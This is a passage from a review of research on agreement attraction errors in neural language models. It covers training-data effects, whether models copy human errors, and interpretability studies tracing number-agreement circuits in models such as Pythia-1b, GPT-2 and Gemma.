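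The phases were less regular in the smallest models and for some verbs. For example, the early preference for "stimulate" over "stimulates" was weak. When the singular form had two tokens, the changes generally came later and the drop in accuracy was smaller. This fits the idea that models learn to use the previous word first and longer sequences later, because predicting the "s" in "admires" from the noun requires looking back two tokens instead of one. Michaelov and Arnett describe their analysis as exploratory, and they can't say whether the models rely on specific word sequences or just learn to use more and more of the context.

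*Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models with Anti-Models* (2020) offers some evidence that short word sequences do cause attraction errors. It describes a way to train an LSTM to discount what it could predict from such sequences alone. The resulting network was much better at agreement than an ordinary LSTM of the same size in sentences with an attractor, but not in sentences without one. We would expect this if sequences such as "bikes are" mislead a model when "bikes" is an attractor and help it when "bikes" is the subject.

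### The choice of training text

The same kind of network can also make different patterns of errors when trained on different texts. Arehalli and Linzen trained five LSTMs on about 80 million words of Wikipedia and five on about one million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, and compared the two groups on three of the human experiments.

| Effect in people | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on the *Wall Street Journal* |
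|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones | Yes | No |
| Prepositional phrases attract more than relative clauses | No difference | Reversed |
| The structurally nearer noun attracts more | Reversed | Reversed |
| With "the boy or the girls", the nearer noun decides | Yes, but much weaker than in people | Yes, and closer to people |

Neither training text made the networks more human-like in every respect. Arehalli and Linzen had expected a network to behave more like people on constructions that appeared more often in its training text, so they counted constructions in both texts with an automatic parser. The networks trained on the newspaper matched people better on subjects joined by "or", although these were more common in Wikipedia (3.5 per thousand sentences, against 2.3 in the newspaper). The networks trained on Wikipedia matched people better on relative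 clauses attached to subjects, although these were almost twice as common in the newspaper (34 per thousand sentences, against 18 in Wikipedia).

Arehalli and Linzen still think the frequency of constructions helps explain the differences. The comparison can't establish this, because the two texts differ in size as well as in style. Even a sample of 500,000 Wikipedia sentences contained 8,963 relative clauses attached to subjects, while the whole newspaper collection had 1,427. The Wikipedia training text therefore contained far more relative clauses in total, although they made up a smaller share of it.

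Wilson and colleagues separated the two factors better. They compared 13 versions of T5, all with 63 million parameters, trained on one million to one billion words of ordinary Wikipedia, Simple English Wikipedia, general web text or transcripts of speech to children. Models trained on more text generally made fewer errors, but with the two simpler sources, more text sometimes led to more errors. This may be because simple text contains few sentences with attractors, so more of it mainly strengthens heuristics that work when there is no attractor.

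*Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well* (2020) tests the effect of training text more directly. It compares recurrent networks trained on an ordinary sample of sentences with networks trained on sentences chosen for their difficult agreement. As the number of attractors rose, accuracy fell quickly for the networks trained on the ordinary sample and much less for the others. The paper concludes that the networks trained on difficult sentences were still using heuristics, only subtler ones. The amount of attraction therefore depends partly on how often verbs in the training text differ in number from the nearest noun, even if that text contains no errors.

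### Did the models copy our mistakes?

A more troubling possibility is that models copy attraction errors that people made in the training text. Von der Malsburg and Padó raise this in discussing their eleven transformers. A model that had learned to copy these errors would have a human-like error profile without processing sentences as people do. It would probably also show the number asymmetry, because most human attraction errors in speech and print involve a plural attractor. Von der Malsburg and Padó add that copying could explain why models from the same family gave similar results, although these models usually have similar designs as well as similar training text.

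Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text, so if 3% of the verbs after a certain kind of preamble are wrong, a perfectly trained model should assign the wrong verb a probability of about 3%. The average surprisals of the eleven transformers imply error rates of about 3.1% after "the slogan on the posters" and 0.7% after "the slogan on the poster". If copying explains the whole effect, the writers of the training text must make errors at roughly these rates. That seems high for edited text, since speakers under pressure in the laboratory make errors after only about 13% of such preambles, but web text includes a lot of unedited writing.

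Several findings show that a network can develop attraction without copying errors from its training text. In the second phase of Michaelov and Arnett's training runs, the models often gave "are" a higher probability than "is" after preambles like "the athlete near the bikes". People surely don't write the wrong verb in most such sentences, so the models must have learned the error from correct sentences where a plural noun comes just before a plural verb. With verbs like "admire", the new errors in this phase came after plural subjects with singular attractors, where people rarely make mistakes.

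Linzen and Leonard's networks had few agreement errors to learn from. Before training, the researchers removed every sentence in which the parser found that the subject and verb disagreed, because such cases were either parsing mistakes or errors by Wikipedia's editors. The networks still showed attraction and the number asymmetry. Some errors may have remained, since the parser might label "cabinets" as the subject in "the key to the cabinets are" and miss the disagreement. These are unlikely to explain error rates of up to 30%. However, the networks were trained only to predict a verb's number, so a language model might behave differently.

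*Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) provides another example, using artificial data. It examines small transformers that translate sentences into logical formulas stating who did what. Given a sentence like "the boy beside the girl slept", they sometimes produced a formula in which the girl slept. A program had generated the training sentences without grammatical errors, so the transformers could not have copied the confusion from people. The comparison with agreement is loose because the task does not involve verb number. The training sentences also had no prepositional phrases attached to subjects, so the transformers may have failed mainly because the construction was new to them.

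So copying is not necessary for attraction, and it can't explain the high error rates of small or partly trained networks. But it could still explain much of the attraction in a well-trained language model. As a model improves, it should lose the errors that come from poor heuristics but keep those that help it predict what people write. If copying is the main cause of the remaining errors, the error rate should level off at the rate in the training text as models get larger, instead of falling towards zero.

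### How to test the copying hypothesis

The first step is to count agreement errors in the model's training text, separately for each kind of preamble. A parser alone is not reliable enough, so people would need to check a sample by hand. In *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022) trained error detectors on two existing collections in which agreement errors are marked, one from learners of English and the other from edits to Wikipedia. The detectors behaved differently depending on which collection they were trained on, so a detector trained on learners' mistakes might miss many attraction errors by fluent writers.

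The second step is to change the errors and train new models. It would be better to correct the wrong verbs than to delete the sentences, because deletion would also remove some of the preambles with attractors, and the share of such preambles affects a model's errors by itself. Researchers could train several models on each of these versions of the text:

| Version of the text | What it tests |
|---|---|
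| Unchanged | The ordinary error profile |
| Attraction errors corrected | Whether the profile depends on human errors |
| More errors of the usual kind added | Whether models copy errors in proportion to their frequency |
| Errors added after plural subjects with singular attractors | Whether the number asymmetry can be reversed by copying |

The crucial comparison uses models trained on the corrected text. If they still show attraction of the usual size, copying is not an important cause, but if the effect nearly disappears, most of it was copied. Training on the versions with added errors would show only that a model can learn to make mistakes if it sees enough of them, which is unsurprising. All the models should be tested on the full set of conditions, including relative clauses, because copying might explain the pattern of errors in common constructions but not in rare ones.

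Von der Malsburg and Padó left the analysis of training data to future work, and nobody seems to have published the complete experiment. Linzen and Leonard came closest by filtering out mismatches, but they did not train comparison networks on the unfiltered text. Michaelov and Arnett's results suggest that small models would be enough for a first attempt, since models of up to 410 million parameters go through clear phases of attraction.

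Counting alone might even settle the question for models whose training text is public. A researcher can compare the rate of wrong verbs in that text with the model's error rate on the same kinds of preamble. If writers make one error in a thousand after phrases like "the slogan on the posters" and the model assigns the wrong verb a probability of 3%, copying can explain only a small part of the effect. The test sentences should be new, however. *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons* points out that BERT was trained on the Wikipedia sentences used in a standard agreement test, and linguists have printed "the key to the cabinets are" so often that a model may have memorized it.

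## Finding the agreement mechanism inside a model

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "is" and "are" cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always favor the same verb. But researchers can record every number a neural network computes as it processes "the key to the cabinets" and assigns probabilities to the two verbs. They can also change some of those numbers and see how the probabilities change, which nobody can do with a person. The three main methods, ordered from the weakest conclusions they support to the strongest, are training a classifier on the recorded activity, ablation and patching.

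### Reading, removing and replacing activity

Probing is the weakest method. A researcher records a network's activity on many sentences and trains a small classifier to predict from it whether the subject was singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains the subject's number, but the network may not use it.

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer to compute the remainder when $a^2 + b$ is divided by 113. A classifier could read $b^2$ from the transformer's activity with perfect accuracy, although the task never requires squaring $b$. The activity identified $b$, and the classifier itself learned to map $b$ to $b^2$. Similarly, a classifier could read grammatical labels from the vectors of Arehalli and Linzen's LSTMs, but the LSTMs' verb predictions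 depended largely on word order.

Ablation tests whether the network needs a component. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) describes three ways to do it. Researchers can set the component's activity to zero, but this may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. They can also replace the component's activity with its average over many sentences, or with its activity on a random sentence. If agreement gets worse, the network needed the component, though perhaps not specifically for agreement. Ablating the same number of random components is a good control. If agreement stays the same, the component may still matter, because another one may be doing the same job.

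Patching shows more precisely what a component contributes. A researcher runs the model on "the keys to the cabinet" and stores its activity, then runs it on "the key to the cabinet" and replaces one component's activity with the stored value. The two phrases differ only in the subject's number. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the component carries that number in a form that later parts of the model use. General damage would lower the probability of "is" without raising "are" above it.

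But patching can only detect differences between the two sentences. A component that helps the model locate the subject might behave the same way after "the key" and "the keys", in which case patching it would change nothing. The method is therefore better at showing how the subject's number reaches the verb than how the model identifies the subject.

### Early results

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to identify the verb's number from the internal activity of an LSTM language model that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on meaningless sentences. Classifiers trained on the second layer's memory were right 91% of the time on sentences where the LSTM gave the right verb form a higher probability, and 65% where it favoured the wrong one. To test whether the LSTM used this information, the researchers paused it just after the subject and adjusted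 its activity slightly to move the classifiers' predictions towards the right number. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual, and its share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. Because the researchers had supplied the right answer, the improvement is little evidence of the LSTM's own ability, but it shows that the choice of verb depended on activity the classifiers had identified.

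In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated the same network's units one at a time. Two of the 1,300 units had an unusually large effect, one only for singular subjects and the other only for plural subjects. Without the first, the network gave the right verb the higher probability 54.2% of the time after preambles like "the boy near the cars", down from 87.2%. Without the second, its accuracy after preambles like "the boys near the car" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%.

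When the verb came right after the subject, removing either unit made little difference, because other units also carried number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such units, which tracked the number of the most recent noun. The network therefore contained a form of the nearest-noun heuristic alongside a separate memory for the subject's number.

Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit whose activity stayed high from the subject to its verb, even across a relative clause, and dropped right afterwards. It had unusually strong connections to the gates of the two number units, so when active it would keep them from replacing the stored number with that of a new noun. This is some of the most direct evidence for a structural rule in a network, because the unit tracked whether the subject's verb had yet to appear. However, its control over the number units was inferred from the connections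 and not tested by changing them.

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied a form of patching to single neurons in transformers. They set one neuron to the value it would have had if the subject had the opposite grammatical number, and measured the relative change $y_{patched}/y - 1$, where $y$ is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They did this for sentences with the verb directly after its subject and for sentences with adverbs, prepositional phrases or relative clauses in between.

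In GPT-2, when the verb directly followed its subject, the effect of the most influential neurons grew steadily towards the last layer. When anything came between the subject and the verb, even a single adverb, the effect peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero by the end. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one for neighbouring words and one for separated ones. Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, showed the same division, but XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders, did not. Constructions that linguists would consider similar also tended to share influential neurons. These results show roughly where agreement happens in the model, but not how information gets from the subject to the verb.

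### One attention head in Gemma

In a transformer, some component has to move the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, looked for this component in Gemma 2B. They used pairs of sentences with a relative clause after the subject and patched each attention head at the last word before the verb. One head in layer 13 had by far the largest effect.

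They then examined the vectors that this head produced. These vectors varied most along a direction that separated sentences with singular subjects from sentences with plural ones. A single neuron in the same layer responded strongly to this difference. Positive activity in the neuron raised the probability of plural forms such as "are" and "were", while negative activity raised the probability of singular forms such as "is" and "has".

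The same head was also the most important one in Spanish, which allowed a strong test of whether the direction encoded number. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction using English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. The model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The most probable words other than verbs stayed mostly the same, so the change was fairly specific to number. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found similar heads in two other Gemma models, although in one the intervention completely reversed the verb preference only for plural subjects.

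This head spread its attention over the sentence, with a slight preference for the word that opens the relative clause, rather than attending mainly to the subject noun. Patching showed that information from the subject had already moved to the word "that" and the verb after it in the middle layers, so a later head could pick up the subject's number from those words without attending to the subject. A head's attention pattern can therefore be a poor guide to what information it moves.

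*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five families of models. Within each model, similar sets of heads tended to matter across languages whose verbs change with the subject. English was more like these languages in the third-person singular, where its verbs change. The results suggest that models reuse heads when choosing verb endings in different languages. They provide little evidence about how models find the subject of an ordinary sentence, because the prompts asked for a verb's conjugation after a pronoun and contained no attractors.

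Heads and neurons may also be the wrong units to study, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then searched for the features that causally affect a behaviour. According to Yao and colleagues, this method produced agreement circuits with fewer than 250 parts in a very small Pythia model and in Gemma 2 2B. Yao and colleagues also cite a 2026 result by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be just as small, and their own analysis uses neurons.

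### Measuring a circuit in Pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues give the most complete account so far of how one model carries number from the subject to the verb. They used pairs of preambles such as "the guard near the doctors" and "the guards near the doctors", which differ only in the number of the subject. In each test, one member of the pair is the base sentence, $b$, and the other is the source, $s$. If $v_b$ and $v_s$ are the verb forms that are correct for each, the agreement gap for the base sentence is

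$$G^b = \text{average of } \log \frac{P(v_b \mid b)}{P(v_s \mid b)}.$$

The gap for the source, $G^s$, is the same quantity with $s$ as the preamble. A model that agrees correctly has a positive $G^b$ and a negative $G^s$.

Suppose that $C$ is a proposed circuit. Its necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when researchers replace its activity with an average, and its sufficiency measures how far patching moves the gap towards that of the source sentence:

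$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow avg}}{G^b}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

Here $G^{C \leftarrow avg}$ and $G^{C \leftarrow s}$ are the gaps for the base sentence after ablation and after patching. A sufficiency of 100% means patching the circuit has the same effect as changing the subject. If patching only caused general damage that left the model with no preference, the gap would be zero, and sufficiency would be only 50% if $G^s$ equals $-G^b$. Any score above 50% would then mean that, on average, the model now prefers the other verb.

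For preambles with a prepositional phrase, the final circuit gave these results in Pythia-1b:

| Condition | Agreement gap | Typical odds, right verb to wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | +3.48 | 32 to 1 |
| Circuit ablated | +0.76 | 2 to 1 |
| Circuit patched from the paired sentence | −2.29 | 1 to 10 |
| Subject itself changed | −3.48 | 1 to 32 |

The last row still compares the verb forms that were right and wrong for the original sentence. From these gaps,

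$$\text{Nec} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = \frac{5.77}{6.96} = 83\%.$$

The circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. Yao and colleagues compared it with a larger set containing the same head and all of the roughly 115,000 neurons in the same layers and word positions. Ablating and patching the larger set gave a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%, each only five percentage points higher than for the circuit.

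They also did the reverse, leaving the circuit unchanged and replacing the activity of all the other neurons in the set with their activity on different sentences. The gap was 3.54 when the subjects of those sentences had the opposite number and 3.68 when they had the same number. The neurons outside the circuit therefore contributed little information about the subject's number.

### Three stages from subject to verb

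Ten of the 18 neurons detect a plural subject. They are in layers 1 to 12 (counting from 0) and act at the position of the subject noun. Yao and colleagues measured their activity on 447 pairs of nouns and 144 other words. All ten were active after plural nouns, but their activity was close to zero after singular nouns and words such as verbs and adverbs. These neurons therefore represent the singular as the absence of a plural. The percolation account explains the human number asymmetry in the same way.

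These neurons probably strengthen a signal that already exists. Yao and colleagues left the neurons of layer 0 out of their analysis because ablating them at the subject made the model much worse at predicting the verb in general. They suspect that this layer first detects whether the noun is plural. Lepori and colleagues similarly found that removing a set of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that distinguished singular from plural nouns reduced agreement accuracy nearly to chance, while removing random sets of the same size did not lower it.

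In the second stage, head 7 of layer 13 carries the subject's grammatical number to the last word before the verb. This head alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. Its output has 256 dimensions, and Yao and colleagues searched for a single direction in that space that could reproduce the whole head's effect. Patching only that direction gave a sufficiency of 71%, while patching everything except that direction gave −3%. As in Gemma, the head's contribution to agreement can be reduced to one value that differs between singular and plural subjects. The most important head in Gemma 2B is also head 7 of layer 13, but this is a coincidence, because the two models have different designs and training.

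The other eight neurons, in the last two layers, affect which verb form the model predicts. Three favour the correct form. One of these is active after plural subjects and makes "are", "were" and "have" more likely, and another is active after singular subjects and makes "is", "was" and "has" more likely. The remaining five work against the correct form, and ablating them all makes the agreement gap about 25% larger. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found a head in Gemma that worked against the correct verb, so such components are probably not unique to one model. Neither study explains what purpose, if any, they serve.

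Yao and colleagues do not claim that this is the whole mechanism. A second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. The selection of neurons also involved judgement. They estimated every neuron's influence from the model's gradients, added some neurons by hand, and removed three of the resulting 21 that seemed redundant, so another team might choose a somewhat different set. But they chose the neurons using 400 pairs of sentences and measured the results on 192 others, so the scores do not just reflect a fit to the sentences used in the search.

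### Does the circuit work in other sentences?

A circuit might work only on the sentences used to find it. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the same 18 neurons and attention head on other constructions and on 80 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, such as "the effects of antimony are". They paired each Wikipedia example with a version they wrote in the opposite grammatical number, in this case "the effect of antimony is".

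| Type of sentence | Example | Agreement gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject's action | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| No second noun | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
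| Wikipedia | The effects of antimony | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with 13 new subject nouns and 36 new pairs of verb forms, with sufficiencies of 82% and 85%. Most additions to the sentence made little difference, but the circuit worked much less well when an adverb came just before the verb. The circuit would not transfer so widely if its neurons had merely memorised "guard" and "is".

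The lower necessity when no noun follows the subject fits Finlayson and colleagues' suggestion that models have a partly separate mechanism for neighbouring words. The transfer to relative clauses is less informative than it looks, because the second noun was always singular. The sentences included "the guards that liked the doctor" but not "the guard that liked the doctors", where people make more errors.

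The circuit shows how the number of "guard" reaches the verb, but not how the model selects "guard" instead of "doctors". This limitation matters more for the choice between rules and heuristics. The subject is the first noun in all the constructed sentences above, so a head that always carried the number of the first noun would pass all these tests. It would also do well on most of Kuncoro and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences with several attractors.

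Yao and colleagues also put phrases such as "at the office" before the preamble, as in "At the office, the guard near the doctors". The circuit still carried the number of "guard", with a sufficiency of 85%, which is hard to explain if the model always uses the first noun. The model might instead use the first noun that does not follow a preposition, which is a better heuristic but still not the structural rule. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to find out what makes the head select the number of "guard", and test sentences like "the composers that the song", in which the next verb agrees with the second noun.

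### The circuit changes while accuracy stays high

Yao and colleagues also looked for the circuit in copies of Pythia-1b saved from step 2,000, when the model had already learned agreement, to the end of training at step 143,000. They ranked the neurons at the subject's position by estimated influence and counted how many they needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They scored each attention head by the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency.

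| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | Under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The head that mattered most at the beginning had almost no effect by the end, and a head that had contributed almost nothing took its place. But 18 of the 21 subject neurons needed at step 18,000 were also in the final set.

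To see how the two changes were related, Yao and colleagues intervened on a neuron twice, once normally and once with a particular head held fixed. Any part of the effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through that head. Early in training, most of the influential neurons acted through the old head. Some then acted through both, and by the end most acted through the new one.

Pythia-410m, a smaller model with ten separate training runs, developed in a similar way. Median accuracy fell from 96.9% at step 2,000 to 91.7% at the end, while the median agreement gap hardly changed. All ten runs needed fewer subject neurons at the end than at step 2,000, and one went from 462 to 6. The most important head changed in six of the ten runs.

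Another run changed even more drastically. At step 50,000 it needed 12 neurons. Training then became unstable for a while, and by the end the run needed 30 neurons, none of them among the original 12. Its accuracy on agreement did not fall, so a behavioural test would not have detected the change.

A circuit therefore describes a particular model at a particular point in training, though the model's overall procedure can stay the same as the circuit changes. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Tigges and colleagues, which followed four tasks in Pythia models and found that the basic algorithm stayed stable while its components changed. In Pythia-1b, an attention head in a late layer carried the subject's number to the verb both before and after the switch. To explain the reorganisation, Yao and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that training first assembles a circuit from features that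 happen to be useful, and that this circuit then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one.

### Models with no single decisive component

Other studies have looked for a decisive component and not found one. Lepori and colleagues developed circuit probing, which searches one block of a transformer at a time, either a layer's attention heads or its neurons, for a small part whose output separates singular subjects from plural ones. They then ablate this part and check whether the model still gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

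In GPT-2 Small, the method found a circuit in the attention block of layer 6. Removing it substantially reduced accuracy, including on sentences with two distractors, while removing random parts of the same size did not. But in GPT-2 Medium, the next larger version, no removal reduced agreement accuracy by much. The method did work for pronouns in this model, where removing part of layer 7 made it worse at choosing between "himself" and "themselves", so a general failure of the method is unlikely to explain the result on verbs.

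Lepori and colleagues suggest that several circuits in GPT-2 Medium may do the same job, so the others compensate when one is missing. They also warn that their method can't show that a computation is absent. Their use of pairwise accuracy to measure success may matter too. Ablating the main head in Pythia-1b reduces the agreement gap from 3.48 to 1.15, but the right verb is still typically about three times as probable as the wrong one. If GPT-2 Medium had a similar head, removing it might barely change pairwise accuracy.

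Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four attention heads in GPT-2 Small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They used sentence openings such as "the flower by the bed is", where "blooming" would fit the flower and "made" would fit the bed. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed". On a scale where 1 means the model behaves as if "flower" were the only noun and 0 means it behaves as if "bed" were, the model's average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

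Timkey and Linzen also compared these heads with random sets of four. The difference was not statistically significant on the scale based on pairs of words like "blooming" and "made", but the four heads had a larger effect than random ones when measured by changes in the probabilities of all possible next words. The study is only indirect evidence about agreement, because the verb was already in the sentence and the test concerned the word after it. But it shows that a head can attend reliably to the subject without being responsible for what the model does with it. In Gemma, by contrast, the most important head did not mainly attend to the subject.

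Africa searched GPT-2 Small for the attention heads needed for agreement and found that their number depended heavily on the test sentences. Twelve heads came close to the full model's accuracy on simple sentences about one person, while a mixture of names, pronouns, tenses and negation required 125 of the 144 heads. These results are weak evidence that agreement is spread across the model, because the simple sentences all had singular subjects and the correct choice never depended on number. When Africa added plural subjects, a circuit of 23 heads scored only 53%, close to chance, while the full model scored 88%. The search also considered only attention heads, although neurons perform much of the agreement computation in Pythia-1b.

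Training the same model again can also change whether a single component is decisive. Among the ten runs of Pythia-410m, the score of the most important head at the end of training ranged from 32% to 88%. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports similar variation in much simpler models, two-layer transformers with one head per layer, trained on artificial agreement sentences. In three of four runs, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%. In the fourth run, some of the information went through the first layer, so blocking that link was not enough to have this effect. GPT-2 Medium's lack of a decisive component may therefore be due to chance in its one training run.

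## Tracing attraction errors to their cause inside the model

To explain an attraction error, researchers need an error profile, which identifies the preambles that lead a model to the wrong verb, and a circuit, which shows how a noun's number reaches the verb. They need sentences in which the attractor clearly affects the model's choice of verb, and interventions that find the components through which it does so. So far they have mostly traced circuits by changing the subject's number and leaving the attractor unchanged, so they know more about how models get the verb right than about how they get it wrong.

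### The subject or the first noun

In "the guard near the doctors", "guard" is both the subject and the first noun, so the circuit in Pythia-1b may be following either. The 80 Wikipedia examples that Yao and colleagues used can't distinguish these possibilities, because each begins with "the" followed by the subject. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also put the subject first in the sentences they used to study Gemma.

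Yao and colleagues placed a noun before the subject in only two sets of sentences. One set begins with a phrase such as "at the office" or "in the garden", and the other with one of six expressions, two of which, "in fact" and "for context", contain a noun. The table also includes a set with an adverb before the verb. A positive gap means the model favours the verb that was right for the original sentence.

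| Change to the preamble | Gap before patching | Gap after patching the circuit | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −2.3 | 83% |
| "Apparently" or "in fact" at the start | +3.0 | −1.9 | 81% |
| "At the office" at the start | +4.3 | −3.0 | 85% |
| "Often" before the verb | +3.7 | +0.6 | 42% |

The gap of 4.3 rules out a strict first-noun heuristic, which would choose the same verb after "at the office, the guard" and "at the office, the guards". The model could still be using a first-noun heuristic that skips nouns after prepositions.

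The opening noun was also singular in every sentence, which weakens the test. The ten neurons that detect plural subjects barely activate on singular nouns, so "office" would give the circuit about as little plural signal as "apparently". If the attention head read from both "office" and "guards", only "guards" would contribute a plural signal, and the model would still choose the right verb. "At the offices, the guard near the doctor" would be a better test, because a head that read from "offices" should push the model towards "are".

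"The marines who the officer" is an even better test. The next verb agrees with "officer", but "marines" comes first and does not follow a preposition, so both versions of the first-noun heuristic predict the wrong verb form. Yao and colleagues' relative clauses, such as "the guard that the doctor liked", do not test this because "liked" has the same form after singular and plural subjects, and the verb they measured comes after the clause and agrees with the first noun.

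Behavioural results partly fill this gap. In the relative clauses that von der Malsburg and Padó gave to their eleven transformers, surprisal averaged 11.2 bits for right verbs and 16.5 for wrong ones, which makes the right verb about 39 times as probable. The difference was smallest after "the marines who the officer", at about 2.6 bits, but even there the right verb was about six times as probable. Those models therefore do not usually follow the first noun. Pythia-1b was not one of the eleven, so we can't assume that its circuit would switch to "officer". Researchers could find out by patching the same attention head in these sentences.

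### Errors in Pythia-1b

Pythia-1b became slightly less accurate after early training, failing on two of 192 pairs of preambles at step 2,000 and on ten at the end of training. Yao and colleagues suggest that the ten final failures, which all involved mismatched nouns, may be attraction errors. Ten is a small number, but Pythia-410m showed a similar decline.

Over the same period, Pythia-1b's average preference for the right verb rose from odds of about 25 to 1 to about 32 to 1, so the model did not become worse at agreement in general. Its preference must have strengthened on some sentences while it weakened or reversed on others.

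The five neurons that oppose agreement are an obvious candidate for the cause of the errors, since removing any one of them widens the agreement gap by 2.7% to 7.0%. But they respond to the number of the subject. Four are active after plural subjects and one after singular subjects, and each favours the opposite verb form. They could still make errors more likely, without carrying the attractor's number, by narrowing the margin that an attractor has to overcome. If so, we would expect more errors after plural subjects, where people make few. Removing the five neurons on the ten failed pairs would show whether the errors disappear.

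The change of attention heads during training is another possible cause. At step 2,000, the leading head took the subject's number almost entirely from the subject noun. The head that had replaced it by the end of training also used the preposition, which had about half as much effect as the noun. The preposition cannot supply the attractor's number, because Pythia processes text from left to right and its vector for "near" contains nothing about "doctors", which comes later.

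The new head might still be more vulnerable for some other reason, and the ten runs of Pythia-410m can be used to check this. The leading head stayed the same in four of them. If changing heads causes attraction errors, those four runs should have gained fewer errors than the other six.

A simpler explanation is that no attention head needs to carry the attractor's number. A transformer predicts the next word from its vector for the last word so far. In "the guard near the doctors", that word is "doctors", so the vector already contains the attractor's number, and attention heads only have to bring in the subject's. In sentences like this, researchers could therefore trace every head that carries the subject's number and still miss the source of the errors.

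Putting "often" after "doctors" removes this difficulty, because the model then has to carry the number of both nouns forward to a later word. But the known circuit works worst on such sentences. The model preferred the right verb as strongly as ever, but patching the circuit no longer reversed that preference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last neurons may be specialised for predictions directly after a noun phrase, in which case other neurons would make the prediction after an adverb. Wagers and colleagues' sentences, which von der Malsburg and Padó also used, have "unsurprisingly" in the same place, so researchers will have to find the missing neurons before they can connect the circuit to the human reading times for those sentences.

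### Attention that spreads to the attractor

*Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (Ryu and Lewis, 2021) connected attraction to attention heads more directly. An attention head resembles cue-based retrieval because it takes most of its information from the earlier words that best match the current one. Ryu and Lewis identified four heads in GPT-2 that consistently attend from a verb to its subject. One of them divided its attention more evenly between the subject and another noun when that noun was similar enough to compete. GPT-2's surprisal at wrong verbs also fell in these cases, in line with human reading times.

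A common measure of this spread is entropy. If $a_i$ is the share of attention that goes to noun $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i.$$

If the subject gets 90% and the attractor 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and an even split gives 1 bit. Swapping the two percentages leaves the entropy unchanged, so entropy does not show which noun gets more.

The parallel with human memory does not explain why the model makes an error. GPT-2 computes the probability of "are" while processing the word before it. Ryu and Lewis measured attention from the verb itself, one step later, and this attention can affect only the predictions of later words. It may still be a good analogy for a reader who searches for a subject after seeing "are". Ryu and Lewis also found that attention spread out in grammatical sentences, where surprisal showed no attraction, so the two measures do not always show the same effect.

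Surprisal and attention entropy again gave different results in Turk and Neu's German experiment. A plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by about 0.6 but raised attention entropy by less than 0.01, under half the standard error. Turk and Neu also took surprisal from a GPT-2-style model and entropy from a BERT-style one, so even a close match between the two measures would not have shown that spread-out attention caused the errors.

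When Ryu and Lewis's four heads were forced to attend only to the distractor, GPT-2's continuations still usually fit the subject instead. Timkey and Linzen, who ran this test, suggest that other parts of the model may carry the same information, or that the heads may have mattered earlier in training and kept their attention pattern after they stopped contributing. The second explanation is plausible because the leading head in Pythia-1b at step 2,000 had almost no effect on agreement by the end of training. It is hard to test in GPT-2 because its developers did not release intermediate checkpoints.

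Specialised heads are also hard to interpret one at a time because, as Timkey and Linzen noted in 2023, one head may track subjects by number and another by meaning, and only the first would wrongly pick out "cabinets" as the subject.

### Producing errors on purpose

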